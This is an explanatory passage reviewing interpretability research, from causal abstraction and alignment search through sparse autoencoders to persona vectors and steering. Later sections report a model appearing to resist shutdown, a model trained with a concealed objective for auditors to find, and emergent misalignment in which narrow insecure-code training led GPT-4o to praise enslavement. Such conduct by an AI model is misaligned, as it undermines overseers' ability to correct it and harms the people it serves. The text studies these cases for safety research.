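A network may spread s over several units that also help to represent c. Suppose one layer of the adding network has just two units, with activations

u = 0.8s − 0.6c

v = 0.6s + 0.8c,

and the next layer calculates the answer as 0.2u + 1.4v. For (1, 2, 3), u is 0.6 and v is 4.2, which gives 6. For (4, 5, 6), u is 3.6 and v is 10.2, which gives 15. Swapping u alone gives 6.6 and swapping v alone gives 14.4, so a researcher who tried one unit at a time would conclude that the layer doesn't hold a + b.

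But 0.8u + 0.6v always equals s, and 0.8v − 0.6u always equals c. If the researcher sets the first combination to 9 and keeps the second at 3, u becomes 5.4, v becomes 7.8, and the network outputs 12. On a graph of u against v, the two combinations are axes turned about 37 degrees from the u and v axes. The layer holds a + b along a direction that doesn't match any single unit.

In a layer with hundreds of units, nobody could find such directions by hand. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search, which learns them. The researcher chooses a high-level model, a layer, and how many directions each variable gets. The computer starts with some rotation of the axes, swaps activations along the chosen directions, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It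 then compares the output with the high-level model's prediction and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent, without changing the network's weights. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds that the method sets aside some directions for activity that has no effect on behaviour. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many directions to swap.

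Geiger and colleagues tested the search on a network that receives two pairs of objects and must output whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. The natural program checks each pair and then compares the results. In a network with 16 units per layer, the search found directions in the first layer for which 100% of the swaps had the predicted effect. The best groups of whole units found by brute force scored 60%, and the whole units closest to the learned directions scored 73%. Guessing would score about 50%. These scores came from the same swaps used to train the rotation, so they show how well the search could fit the network rather than how well the result predicts new cases.

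The researchers then tested whether the directions for "the first two match" represented sameness or only stored the objects for later comparison. Their attempt to isolate the first object's identity scored only 51%, which suggests that the network had already computed whether the objects matched.

A second experiment used a BERT network that judged pairs of sentences differing in one word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. The search found directions that seemed to represent whether one word implies the other, and again 100% of swaps had the predicted effect. But the same check showed that these directions could be split into one set for the first word and another for the second, with 98% accuracy. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the original test couldn't distinguish between these explanations. The network seemed to be storing the two words rather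 than the relation the researchers had attributed to it.

### What does a score of 70% mean?

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried the adding example on a real language model. They trained GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without a mistake, then ran alignment searches at each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4 they could find a, b and c separately, so the model had not started adding. By layer 11 they could find only the total.

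Between these layers, "form a + b first" did better than the other two orders, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to c when it processes b. But even this description was only partly accurate. The only description that scored 100% at every layer was the trivial one, that the model computes a + b + c, which makes no claim about the steps.

Pîslar and colleagues noted that an analysis in which 70% of the swaps succeed could be mostly right or completely misleading about the network. They proposed using different descriptions for different inputs, and the trivial description where nothing better works. They call the share of inputs with a non-trivial description the strength of the explanation. In a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single descriptions with perfect accuracy covered at most half the inputs, while one combination of descriptions covered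 75% and another 88%.

A combination like this is longer than a single description, much as describing Dennett's picture as five bars requires a list of exceptions. Pîslar and colleagues also chose which description to use for each input based on the results of the swaps. Without a separate rule for assigning new inputs to descriptions, the combination cannot predict what the network will do with them.

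### When the translation does the work

The searches so far used rotations, which can only combine activations by weighted sums. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, and the only test is swaps between real inputs, then almost any algorithm for a task qualifies as a causal abstraction of almost any network that performs it.

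The adding example shows roughly why. Suppose a network forms b + c first, but someone wants to show that it forms s = a + b. They invent a code for the activations of one layer, with one slot for s and other slots for everything else. A swap combines the s slot from (4, 5, 6) with the other slots from (1, 2, 3), then turns the mixed code back into activations. No real input needs to have this mixed code, so the inventor can make it stand for activations from which the network outputs 12. If they do the same for every other pair of inputs, all the swaps succeed, even though the inventor, rather than the network, added 9 and 3.

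The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that each layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. It also assumes that the network performs the task correctly, so it doesn't apply to untrained networks, which Sutter and colleagues studied by experiment.

They returned to the task with four objects, but replaced the rotation with a more flexible translation, a small reversible neural network. Rotations did badly in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but the flexible translation was nearly perfect in every layer. So the conclusion that the separate checks of the two pairs are gone by the third layer depends on allowing only rotations. On a network with random weights, which could not do the task, the most flexible translation still scored over 80%.

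The results for language models were more extreme. In the test sentences, two people find something and one gives it to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana next. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models of several sizes, and with a flexible translation the algorithm matched even the untrained ones in 100% of swaps. With rotations, the score followed the models' real ability much more closely and was nearly perfect only after training.

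The flexible translations worked on new sentences with familiar names, but did badly on sentences with names they had not been trained on. They also failed to make every algorithm fit. In the task with four objects, a description in which the network just copies the first object scored about 50% even with a flexible translation. Sutter and colleagues suspected that their translation was too small to make it fit.

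One restriction is to allow only rotations or other linear translations. One reason to do so is that every unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so it can read a quantity stored along a direction in a single step. If extracting the quantity takes much more computation, the rest of the network may be unable to use it. In the main experiment with four objects, the flexible translation had ten layers, while the network it translated had only three.

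But networks may store some information in forms that no rotation can separate, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found evidence of this. They describe a dilemma in which a researcher who allows only linear translations could miss a real mechanism, while one who allows any translation can find mechanisms that aren't there. They suggest using linear translations when there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise balancing a translation's accuracy against its complexity, but they know of no principled way to set that balance. Linear translations can also mislead. When Geiger and colleagues ran their search on untrained networks, it scored no better than chance on small ones but higher when the hidden layers were far larger than the input.

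### Several explanations can pass

Simple translations can also leave researchers with too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on the XOR task described earlier. The network was small enough for them to search through its possible explanations, which were built from simple logical steps such as "and" and "or".

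In one search, the researchers started from the network's parts. They deleted units and connections in every possible way and found 85 smaller networks that still gave the right answer to every input. They then labelled each remaining unit with a logical step that fitted its activations, and found an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels per smaller network. In another search, they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for units that could hold their variables. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network in which every swap gave the predicted result, including matches for both algorithms.

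Many of these explanations differ only in where they place the same algorithm. This matters less than a disagreement about the algorithm itself, because a network may hold the same value in two successive layers, and both locations would then be correct. But the two algorithms use different steps, and the swaps could not show which steps the network takes.

The XOR task may make this problem look worse than it is. It has only four inputs, which form 16 ordered pairs, and every answer is yes or no, so few tests can expose a wrong explanation. The adding task has a million pairs and 28 possible answers. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logical tasks at once, although the number no longer clearly fell beyond four tasks.

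The typical number of perfect matches rose sharply with the size of the network, from 8 with two units in each hidden layer to 3,700 with five. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 smaller networks that could do the work of its last few layers. They accept that language models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale has to show why.

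Researchers may not always need a single explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different terms but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network give the same predictions for everything an engineer might do to it, the engineer can use either. But the two XOR wirings produce different errors when the same unit fails, so it matters which one a network contains. Two explanations that pass the same swaps may give different predictions for another change, such as switching off a unit. Researchers can then test that change, just as they can use a swap from (4, 6, 9) to distinguish explanations that a swap from (4, 5, 6) cannot.

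Méloux and colleagues considered a rule of always choosing the explanation with the fewest parts, but doubted that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a different explanation. They thought it more promising to require an explanation to account for the whole network, including a causal reason for anything it leaves out.

### When are two explanations the same?

To count rival explanations, researchers have to know when two of them are the same. "Form a + b, then add c" and "form b + a, then add c" are obviously the same, but larger cases are less clear. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. By this standard, "form a + b first" and "form b + c first" are different even if some network fits both, because other networks fit only one.

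Sun and Toneva test whether two networks work in the same way without needing to know what that way is. Nobody can check every possible network, so they compare samples. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task, so a variant should have the same explanation as the original. They measure how close two networks are by how well a linear translation can turn the activations of one into those of the other. If each original network is always closer to its own variants than to the other original, the score is 0. If it is closer to its own variants only half the time, the score is 1, and the two originals probably work in the same way.

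They checked the method on networks whose workings they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and turned each into 100 different networks. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks that shared a program had high scores. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01.

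Sun and Toneva then used the task of naming the person who receives something. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes share one method for this task and that two sizes of GPT-2 share another. The scores mostly agreed with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that works in the same way. But to make the variants, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts of each model matter for the task, and for the language models they relied on the earlier studies.

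Their definition also depends on which translations researchers permit. Sutter and colleagues showed that a network may fit almost any explanation if every translation is allowed. We then learn very little by comparing explanations.

### What does a passed test show?

If 95% of a team's swaps succeed, the evidence supports the claim that, for numbers from 1 to 10, certain directions in a certain layer act like a + b in about 95% of cases. This is narrower than reporting that the network "adds the first two numbers first", but it lets the team predict the results of new swaps of the same kind and control the network's answer by setting s. It also goes beyond what a probe can show, because it concerns what the network uses. The swaps don't show what the network would do with 50, or that no other description would pass the same test.

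A swap can also put a network in a state that it never reaches in normal use. This was not a problem in the example with two units, because the swapped activations were the ones that (4, 5, 3) would produce. In a large network, they may not match what any real input would produce, and may turn on connections that normally do nothing. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that this can give a false picture of how a network works. Defenders of alignment search answered that such an explanation still lets people predict and control the network. Both can be right, since people may be able to steer a network in an unusual state without knowing what it does in ordinary ones.

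The permitted translation matters because nothing in the network is labelled "a + b". The simple model doesn't describe the network until someone specifies which activations correspond to s, so the translation is part of the explanation and adds to its length. With two units, the translation is a single angle. For GPT-2 small, Pîslar and colleagues searched for 256 directions among several thousand activations, and listing those directions in full would take roughly a million numbers. "Form a + b, then add c" is a short description, but the translation that links it to GPT-2 small is far longer than a table of all 1,000 answers.

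A team can show that the match between its description and the network isn't produced by the translation between them. To do this, it can test the translation on inputs that differ in kind from those used to find it, such as new names, and run the same search for a translation on an untrained network. If the untrained network scores just as well, the result is not evidence about what the network learned in training.

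## How far do explanations built up from a network's parts reach?

Researchers who explain trained networks from their parts usually call their work mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. The translation is nearly complete for a few tiny networks, but for large language models it covers only some features and prompts. Researchers disagree about whether these partial results have been worth the effort.

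### Addition on a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. For example, 60 + 70 gives 17, which is 130 − 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised those but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it began to get nearly all the others right, so it must have learned a method that works for new sums.

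The network treats each number as a position on a dial. It represents a number a by two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle of one step. To turn the dial by a and then by b, it combines the coordinates of the two numbers:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

On an ordinary clock, where one step is 30 degrees, 10 has the coordinates (0.5, −0.87) and 3 has (0, 1). The formulas give (0.87, 0.5), the position of 1 o'clock, which is three hours after 10. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct.

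One dial is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The network therefore uses five. One step covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of the 113 parts of a full turn, depending on the dial. On the first dial, eight steps cover 112 parts, nearly a full turn. For 60 + 70, the wrong answer 25 is eight steps from 17, so it scores 0.998 on this dial. If all five dials count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 only about 1.4.

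Nanda and colleagues checked this account by changing the network. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, its loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been adding noise. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with short formulas, each using a single frequency. This raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the network's accuracy.

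The account does very well on the tests of a useful description. Five whole numbers and a few formulas stand in for about 226,000 weights, and they predict how the network handles new sums and how it behaves when its parts are changed. They also helped to explain the sudden improvement late in training, because the researchers could track the five frequencies as the network learned. It had built the method gradually while it was still failing on new sums, and its answers to them improved suddenly only later, as it shed what it had memorised.

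But finding the method took a lot of manual work, on a task with a known mathematical structure. Jun-Yong Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, points out that the researchers could decode the network only because they recognised the mathematics of waves. Another network might use an equally short method that nobody recognises.

### A second method, or the same one?

Small changes to the network's design seemed to change its method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. In a transformer, a component called attention determines how much each token draws on the others. Some of their networks learned these weights, as usual, while others were designed to always give the two numbers equal weight.

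The networks with fixed attention seemed to average the two positions instead of adding the angles. On a clock face, the midpoints of 12 and 1 and of 6 and 7 lie on the same line through the centre, and both pairs add up to 1 on a 12-hour clock. Each sum has its own line, so a network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines cross. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

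Zhong and colleagues called the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza. If a network uses the Pizza, its score for the right answer should shrink as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the dial:

score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

"The Clock and the Pizza" tested a network with fixed attention using one dial at a time. Its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. A network with ordinary attention didn't have this weakness. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. That network got 33% of sums right with one dial and 91% with three, because each dial works for some of the sums that the others get wrong.

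If networks with similar designs learn different methods for such a simple task, researchers might have to start again with every new model. But in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a Clock network and a Pizza network from the original study and concluded that both work in the same way. They studied all the hidden units that used the same dial as a group. In both networks, the weighted sums entering these units formed a disc of midpoints, a pattern that was thought to distinguish the Pizza. They argue that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

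In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe what all these networks have in common. They start from an old theorem about remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, although each remainder alone fits many numbers. Each dial in the network likewise leaves several candidates, such as 17 and 25 in the example above, and only the right answer fits every dial well. From this they predicted that the number of dials a network needs grows slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus, and they confirmed it for moduli of very different sizes.

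In the broadest description, the network puts the numbers on several dials and picks the answer on which the dials agree. That description has held up better than the account of how the network forms the sum. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies of this task that found the numbers arranged in a circle.

### How language models add

General language models also seem to use dials. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98%. The activations for each number lay close to a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with dials of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. For 36 + 59, the ten-step dial gives the last digit, 5, and even an imprecise reading of the 100-step dial gives a number near 95.

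The researchers tested this on GPT-J by giving it a sum with the wrong first number and then overwriting that number's activations. When they inserted the model's actual activations for the right number, its output moved back towards the right answer. Activations calculated from the helix, with nine terms, had 86% of that effect, compared with 37% for a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. The helix did less well when the model had to multiply a number by 1.5, so the models may represent numbers in other ways too.

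Kantamneni and Tegmark found which layers of GPT-J build the position of the sum and which layers read it, but not how the model combines the two angles. They note that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate this step in their small network either. They also accept that a model may use other methods besides rotation. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb, each held in a few units. The two accounts may overlap, because a unit that responds to every sum ending in 5 could be applying a rule of thumb or detecting an angle.

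### More features than units

The small adding network was easy to understand partly because most of its hidden units each used only one dial. In a language model, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving them directions that partly overlap.

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in networks with as few as two hidden units. When features were seldom present together, the two units could store five of them, with their directions arranged like the points of a regular pentagon. If the first feature has a strength of 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, while the readings are 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the two far ones. The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and set anything negative to zero, which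 leaves only the first feature.

The trick fails if the first and third features are on together. Their readings are then 0.19 each, while the second feature, which is off, has a reading of 0.62. The subtraction leaves only the second feature, which is the wrong one. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, as is true of most topics in a text. Because of superposition, a researcher who studies the two units one at a time will find that each responds to a mixture of features.

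A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It turns the activations of one layer into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the list. Training reduces

(error in the rebuilt activations)² + λ × (sum of the numbers in the list),

where λ sets the penalty for using more of the list. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one feature.

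In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When the team set it far above its normal level, the model generated text claiming to be the bridge, so the entry affected the output as its label suggested. But autoencoders leave a lot out. When OpenAI researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million entries, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computation.

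The entries can also mislead. David Chanin and colleagues found one that seemed to mean "starts with S" but stayed off for the word "short", because a separate entry for that word also encoded its first letter. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting weights, and in one large case only 30% of the entries matched. If the entries were the units the model itself uses, most should have appeared both times.

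### A practical test of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Some requests were disguised in ways that the training examples had not covered. If an autoencoder had isolated the model's own feature for harmful intent, a detector built on that feature should have worked well on the disguised requests.

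The baseline, a linear probe that takes one weighted sum of the model's ordinary activations, was almost perfect even on the disguised requests. The best single entry from the autoencoder could not fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 entries fitted them but did clearly worse than the probe on the disguised requests. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed about half the gap. The team moved most of its effort elsewhere, though it still found autoencoders useful for finding flaws in datasets.

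This was one task, and it favoured the probe, which learns from labelled examples of what it has to find. An autoencoder might still help someone who doesn't know what to look for. But in 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two methods on 113 datasets, including ones with few or mislabelled examples, and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders.

A more damaging result came in 2026, when Anton Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from features they had chosen themselves, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. The autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features. On real language models, the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed important parts at random values. These versions scored 0.87 for how easily their entries could be explained,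 and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. An entry with a sensible label is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found a part of the model.

### Tracing one answer through a large model

A list of features, even a correct one, does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps in between and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. The team trained a replacement, made of 30 million sparse features, for the parts of the model that process each token separately. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and drew the result as an attribution graph. They then removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

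In one example, the team asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" a more likely answer. The graph also had a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to combine a two-step inference with a memorised association. To test the graph, the team replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

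The same method gave an account of how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer, while another used the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit, 5. The features for "6 and 9" also switched on in text that did not mention addition, such as when the model had to work out a journal's year from its volume number. This account agrees well with the idea of separate dials for size and last digit, though the researchers reached it in a different way.

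The team reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come mostly from that quarter. A prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. Each graph takes the model's attention as given, so it cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another, although the team extended the method to attention later in 2025. The graph also contains error terms, which stand for whatever the replacement features fail to reproduce. Without these terms, the replacement for a smaller model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

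Labels are another weak point. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that people can read such substitutes only by imposing their own abstractions on them, which are then easy to mistake for the model's concepts. The swap from Texas to California partly answers this objection, since it would probably not have produced "Sacramento" if the labels were wrong, but most labels in most graphs have not passed such a test.

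The replacement may not always be necessary. In 2026 Aryaman Arora and colleagues traced the same kind of question about capitals through the ordinary units of a language model. They found small groups of units that carried out the step from city to state, and altering those units could change the answer. On a task about matching verbs to their subjects, about a hundred units were enough to control the model's behaviour. Superposition may therefore be less of an obstacle for some tasks than researchers had assumed.

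Sometimes a list of features hides a simpler pattern. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku knows when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. Separate features responded to different line lengths, but together they marked points along a single curve. The model's position on that curve showed how many characters it had written on the current line. Saying that the model counts characters and compares the count with the line width is shorter than listing the features, and the researchers supported this description with interventions.

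### Has the work paid off?

In their AI Frontiers article of May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that the returns from all this had been "roughly nonexistent". They listed four disappointments besides sparse autoencoders. Pictures designed to show what a unit responds to were often too strange to interpret. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished with a different set of texts. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handled one task, but their explanation held up less well when they slightly changed the task's format.

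The list fairly represents how often early findings have failed to hold up, but it is less fair as a verdict on explaining networks from their parts. Saliency maps describe the input, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), puts them in a separate category from mechanistic methods. The list also omits the adding networks, where the explanation was short and passed demanding tests. In the BERT and Chinchilla cases, researchers claimed that a pattern held over a wider range than it did.

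Some researchers had already lowered their aims. Neel Nanda, who led both the work on modular addition and DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote earlier that month that interpretability would not reliably detect a deceptive AI. He added that no other known method would either, so interpretability was still worth having as one safeguard among several. In December 2025 his team announced that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team would choose problems that matter for safety, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on concrete tasks.

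That summer, for example, two members of the team did not need to trace any circuits to investigate why a model had appeared to resist being shut down in an experiment by other researchers. They read the model's written reasoning and changed the instructions to say clearly that shutdown took priority. The resistance disappeared, which suggested that the model had been confused about what its users wanted.

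In the same month, Leo Gao, who worked on the sparse models described earlier, argued that researchers should still aim to understand networks fully and that they can measure their progress towards that goal. The two positions differ more on how to spend limited time than on the evidence. A simple method can be enough for a problem that someone has already noticed, but a fuller understanding might reveal one that nobody has thought to test for.

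Some evidence suggests that looking inside a network helps find hidden problems. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, some with the help of sparse autoencoders, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. But the training data helped too, so the result does not show how much the autoencoders contributed. Barez and colleagues still consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the dangerous failures that ordinary testing misses.

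The failures show that particular tools are unreliable, and that an explanation which took months to find may cover only a small part of what a model does. They are weaker evidence that there is nothing to find. Jonas and Kording also failed to explain their chip, even though it had an explanation. But defenders of the programme cannot blame the tools indefinitely. They could first test each tool on networks whose workings they already know. If a tool reliably found the structure in those networks but found none in a language model, that would be stronger evidence that the model has no high-level description. Sparse autoencoders have not yet met the first condition, since they recovered only 9% of the features in Korznikov's artificial data.

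## Can a network be explained from the top without tracing its parts?

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott used meteorology and psychology to argue that researchers should start with the large-scale patterns in a network rather than its units and circuits. A forecaster can predict rain from pressure, temperature and wind without tracking individual air molecules. Psychologists measured how quickly people forget a list of words decades before anyone recorded from a human neuron.

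Neither weather forecasting nor psychology works purely from the top down. Forecasting programs divide the air into boxes several kilometres wide, but they calculate rainfall with formulas that physicists based partly on the study of droplets. Psychologists did start above the level of neurons. Keller and Eisenmann recount that early cognitive scientists considered neuroscience premature because nobody knew which algorithms the neurons carried out. But these scientists also thought behaviour alone was not enough, and they proposed inner steps that could explain how people solve problems.

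Holtzman and Tan argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) that experiments on a language model's behaviour are a science in their own right. They point out that researchers discovered that models do better at mathematics when told to think step by step by prompting them, not by studying their weights.

Keller and Eisenmann describe a case in which prompts also narrowed down an explanation. In a classic test of whether someone understands false beliefs, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 passed this test, but when Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often failed to see that the person would now know about the popcorn. Many of these errors disappeared when other researchers later spelled out what a transparent bag lets a person see, so the errors came partly from misunderstanding transparent bags rather than beliefs.

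Researchers cannot tell two networks apart by behaviour alone if both give the same answer to every input, as the XOR wirings do. Many who work top-down therefore also study activations, but they look for patterns across a whole layer rather than tracing how individual units produce them.

### How to find a direction for a trait

In 2023 Andy Zou, Hendrycks and colleagues named this approach representation engineering. To find a direction for honesty, they gave a model statements under two opposed instructions, to act as an honest person or as an untruthful one, and recorded the activations each time. They then looked for the direction in which the two sets of activations differed most consistently. The simplest method is to subtract the average of one set from the average of the other.

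Suppose a layer has two units, with average activations of (4, 3) when the instructions call for a trait and (1, −1) when they call for its opposite. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so a step of length 1 in this direction is

d = (3, 4) / 5 = (0.6, 0.8).

Researchers read the trait from new activations by multiplying each one by the matching number in d and adding the results. Activations of (2, 1) give 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which is near the middle, since the average reading is 4.8 for the trait and −0.2 for its opposite. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken the trait by adding or subtracting a multiple of d while the model is running, which they call steering. Adding 2d turns (2, 1) into (3.2, 2.6) and raises the reading to 4, while subtracting 2d lowers it to 0.

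Zou and colleagues tested a model with 13 billion weights on questions that invite popular misconceptions. Adding a fixed direction to its activations raised its accuracy from about 36% to 42%, and computing a new contrast for each question raised it to 54%. They also found that adding a direction for happiness made a model more likely to carry out harmful requests, an effect that is hard to predict from the direction's name.

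### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues automated the method. The user supplies a trait, such as evil or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), with a short description. A language model then writes five pairs of opposed instructions and 40 questions, half for finding the direction and half for testing it. The researchers called the resulting direction a persona vector and found such vectors in two open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. Another language model scored the answers for each trait.

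A persona vector is short, with 3,584 numbers in the smaller model. It also predicts new cases. Readings taken just before an answer began had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.83 with the answer's score for the trait. But much of this correlation came from large differences between prompts, such as whether the instructions encouraged the trait. Among similar prompts, the readings predicted the score less well.

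### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

A harder case for any high-level account came in February 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and received code with security flaws and no warning. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious or otherwise against human interests, such as praise for enslaving people. The original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

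Another version of the experiment used the same unsafe code, but the users said they needed it for a class on computer security. This training produced almost no misalignment, so the code itself cannot explain the change. The two versions differed in what the examples implied about whoever was answering, which suggests a high-level explanation in which the original training made the model act more like a malicious character in general.

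Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to test this idea. They trained models on several kinds of bad example, including faulty medical advice and wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and measured how far training moved the activations along each vector. This movement correlated with the change in the corresponding trait at 0.76 to 0.97. In a separate study, Anna Soligo and colleagues took a direction from one misaligned model and removed it from models trained on different bad examples, which eliminated most of their misaligned answers.

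Chen and colleagues also added the "evil" vector while they trained a model on the bad examples, then removed it afterwards. If the added vector already makes the bad answers more likely, gradient descent should change the weights less in that direction. The trained models showed much less of the trait, and they kept more of their general ability than models steered away from the trait after training. The account thus predicted the result of an unusual intervention.

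### How steering fails

In 2024 Daniel Tan, David Chanin and colleagues tested steering on dozens of behaviours with multiple-choice questions. Its effect varied greatly from one question to the next, and for some behaviours it pushed the answer the wrong way on almost half the questions. This was partly because the steering direction could encode a preference for answering "A" or "Yes" along with the behaviour the researchers wanted. An average improvement can hide such failures, because the average can still rise when steering makes a model more honest on 60 questions and less honest on 40.

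Simple instructions may also work better than steering. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues compared ways of making two models write about a given concept, and prompting beat every steering method they tried. Subtracting average activations worked much better for detecting concepts than for controlling them. Strong steering also makes the text incoherent, because it pushes activations beyond the range the rest of the network learned to handle.

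Without testing a particular direction, nobody can yet predict which questions it will work on. This is a serious weakness in a description of a network, even one that often predicts the effect of an intervention.

### Does a trait direction explain or only label?

The researcher chooses the name of a direction, but the subtraction includes everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. Suppose that, in the example above, the first unit tracks malice and the second tracks theatrical language. Fictional villains tend to have both. A harmless pirate story might have activations of (1, 5), which give a reading of 0.6 + 4 = 4.6, almost as high as the average for villains. Someone who had named the direction "malice" would wrongly flag the story as malicious. Adding the direction to the model's activations would increase malice, but it would increase theatrical language more.

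A high-level description of a network can be like a patient's temperature, which predicts how ill the patient will feel and can be lowered with a drug, but doesn't identify the infection. Saying that the patient is hot because of a fever only renames the symptom, whereas saying that three patients became ill for the same reason is a claim that could be wrong. The work on emergent misalignment makes the second kind of claim, that different bad examples moved models along a shared direction, and the removal experiments could have refuted it.

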